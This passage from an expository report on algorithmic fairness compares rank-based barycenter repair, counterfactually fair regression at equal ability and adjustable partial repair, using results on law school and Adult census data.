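The two pairings can run in opposite directions. In a synthetic example by Generali Lince and colleagues, the observed feature rises with ability in one group and falls with it in the other. Without noise, a student with an ability of 0.9 has a feature value of 0.9 and would have had −0.9 in the other group. Matching by rank instead pairs this student with someone whose feature value is −0.1 and whose ability is 0.1.

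On real data, Black and colleagues compared their pairs with counterfactuals from a published causal model of law school applicants. For a model that predicts who will finish in the top half of the class, 835 Black applicants had a worse prediction than their transport counterpart, and 811 had a worse prediction than their causal counterfactual. Nobody had a better prediction in either comparison. Because the model used race directly and both methods changed it, these similar counts are only limited evidence that the methods agree. The flipsets also differed somewhat, and the transport flipset included more applicants with high grades and test scores.

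### Matching only people of equal ability

The counterfactually fair regression of Generali Lince and colleagues avoids the reversed pairing because it compares ranks only among individuals of equal ability. Its theory assumes that ability is independent of the protected attribute.

Since few people have exactly the same ability, the method divides the ability scale into intervals and repairs the predictions within each one. Wide intervals mix people of different ability, while narrow ones contain too few people to estimate ranks well. With the best interval width, the remaining unfairness (the squared W2 distance from the groups to their barycenter at equal ability) shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of records. Halving it therefore requires at least eight times as many records. There is also a proof that no method can approach the best fair predictor faster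 than n^(−1/3) in the worst case.

The guarantee holds with high probability for one particular sample, but its constant is very large. With two groups and distributions that change with ability at a moderate rate (1 in the paper's units), the bound exceeds the largest possible unfairness until n reaches about 2.6 million. For smaller datasets, the evidence has to come from experiments.

Generali Lince and colleagues predicted first-year law school grades and estimated ability in two ways, with a causal model and with a neural network. They compared their repair with the ordinary barycenter repair and with a model that uses only the ability estimate. All figures are relative to the unrepaired model:

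| Ability estimate | Method | Error | Unfairness at equal ability | Overall unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal model | Ability only | 1.086 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Causal model | Ordinary repair | 1.052 | 0.088 | 0.005 |
| Causal model | Repair at equal ability | 1.054 | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| Neural network | Ability only | 1.003 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Neural network | Ordinary repair | 1.024 | 16.6 | 0.007 |
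| Neural network | Repair at equal ability | 1.002 | 0.20 | 0.77 |

With the causal estimate, the new repair was almost as accurate as the ordinary one and left about a tenth as much unfairness among students of equal ability. With the neural network's estimate, it left 77 percent of the overall unfairness between Black and white students, compared with 0.2 percent before.

This is probably because the causal model assumes that ability has the same distribution in every racial group, so nearly the whole gap in predicted grades counts as bias. The neural network's estimates apparently differed between the groups, so the repair treated most of the gap as a difference in ability. The method equalises predictions for people of equal estimated ability, so how much of the gap it removes depends on the choice of ability estimate.

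### Does equal rank mean equal merit?

The ordinary barycenter repair makes the same kind of assumption when it gives people of equal rank the same score. *Matching Code and Law* (Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann, 2017) describes two opposing views of this assumption, using terms from earlier work. In the first, "we're all equal", the groups have the same true distribution, and any difference in their scores comes from bias or bad measurement. In the second, "what you see is what you get", the scores are correct.

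If the first view is right, matching by rank can recover the truth, as with the supervisors who rated one group too high and the other too low. This works for any distortion that preserves the order of people within each group. Matching fails if the measurement is also less reliable for one group, because luck then partly determines that group's ranks.

If the score differences between groups reflect real differences in performance, people with the same rank in their own groups may not perform equally well. Zehlike and colleagues illustrate the problem with a college where scores range from 0 to 0.5 in group A and from 0.5 to 1 in an equally large group B. Full repair moves both groups to the range from 0.25 to 0.75. The best applicant in A and the worst in B both start near 0.5, but repair raises the first to 0.75 and lowers the second to 0.25.

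An example by Black and colleagues shows how the dispute affects an audit. The only feature is the number of earlier arrests, which tends to be higher in one group. Matching by rank pairs someone with one arrest in the less-arrested group with people in the other group who have two to four, so a risk model based on arrests appears to discriminate. An audit that compares people with the same number of arrests finds much less discrimination. Matching by rank, like parity itself, is easier to defend if heavier policing explains the difference in arrests.

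A gap can also be real and unjust, for example when one group attended worse schools. Then rank within the group shows what someone achieved compared with people who had similar opportunities, but it overstates how well they would perform today. Zehlike and colleagues suggest giving more weight to equality between groups in decisions that open up future opportunities, such as scholarships, and less in those that recognise past achievement, such as awards.

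### An adjustable answer

Their algorithm lets the decision maker choose a position between the two views. Like the partial repair of Feldman and colleagues, it moves every score a fraction θ of the way to the barycenter, but here the decision maker chooses θ by judging where the gap comes from. In the supervisors' ratings, 4 points of the 10-point gap were real, so the right value is 0.6, which removes the other 6 points.

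In the college example, suppose scores are spread evenly within each group and the college admits the top half of all applicants. At θ = 0.5, it admits 25 percent of A and 75 percent of B. Reaching a disparate impact ratio of 0.8 requires a θ of about 0.89.

Zehlike and colleagues also allow a different θ for each group, for instance a higher one for Black men if the scores are most biased against them. θ makes explicit how much of the gap is treated as bias, but someone still has to estimate that share, and using a single θ per group assumes it is the same at every rank. If θ is also used to express how much equality a society wants in college admissions or housing, the same number combines an estimate of bias with a political choice.

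### Parity by lowering scores

A common objection to parity is that a developer can reach it by making one group worse off without helping the other, for example by rejecting everybody. The barycenter repair limits this because it keeps the population's average score the same, but fewer people may still pass a fixed mark. In the test from the start of the report, 31 percent of group A and 0.1 percent of group B pass when the mark is 65. After full repair, 9 percent of each group passes. If the groups are equally large, the overall pass rate falls from 15.5 to 9.1 percent. Lowering the mark to 62.6 would restore the original rate.

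The results of Kim and colleagues on the Adult data show a much larger fall. These are the shares of people with a favourable prediction, calculated from their counts:

| Training | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness measure | 27.5% | 8.6% | 21.3% |
| Fairness constraint | 20.3% | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| Adversarial training | 16.3% | 9.6% | 14.1% |
| FTM | 11.4% | 9.1% | 10.6% |
| Penalty on the parity gap | 1.6% | 6.1% | 3.1% |

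FTM nearly closed the gap, but almost entirely by withdrawing favourable predictions from men. In total, 1,364 men lost one, while 29 women gained one and 11 lost one. The fairness constraint left a larger gap, but only 629 men lost a favourable prediction and 262 women gained one. Kim and colleagues count a change as undesirable only if a man gains a favourable prediction or a woman loses one. FTM did better by that measure, with 11 undesirable changes compared with 35 for the constraint, because the measure excludes the 1,364 men who lost favourable predictions.

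A repair can also avoid lowering anyone's score by giving each person the higher of the two groups' scores at their rank. This changes scores more overall, but it helps if the organisation can approve more people, as a lender might. If a college has a fixed number of places, the higher scores only raise the pass mark, and each extra place for one group is still one fewer for the other.

Repair can hurt the group it should help. Zehlike and colleagues warn that if a generally disadvantaged group scores above the barycenter in a particular setting, a high θ removes part of its advantage. They advise checking how each group performs before choosing θ.
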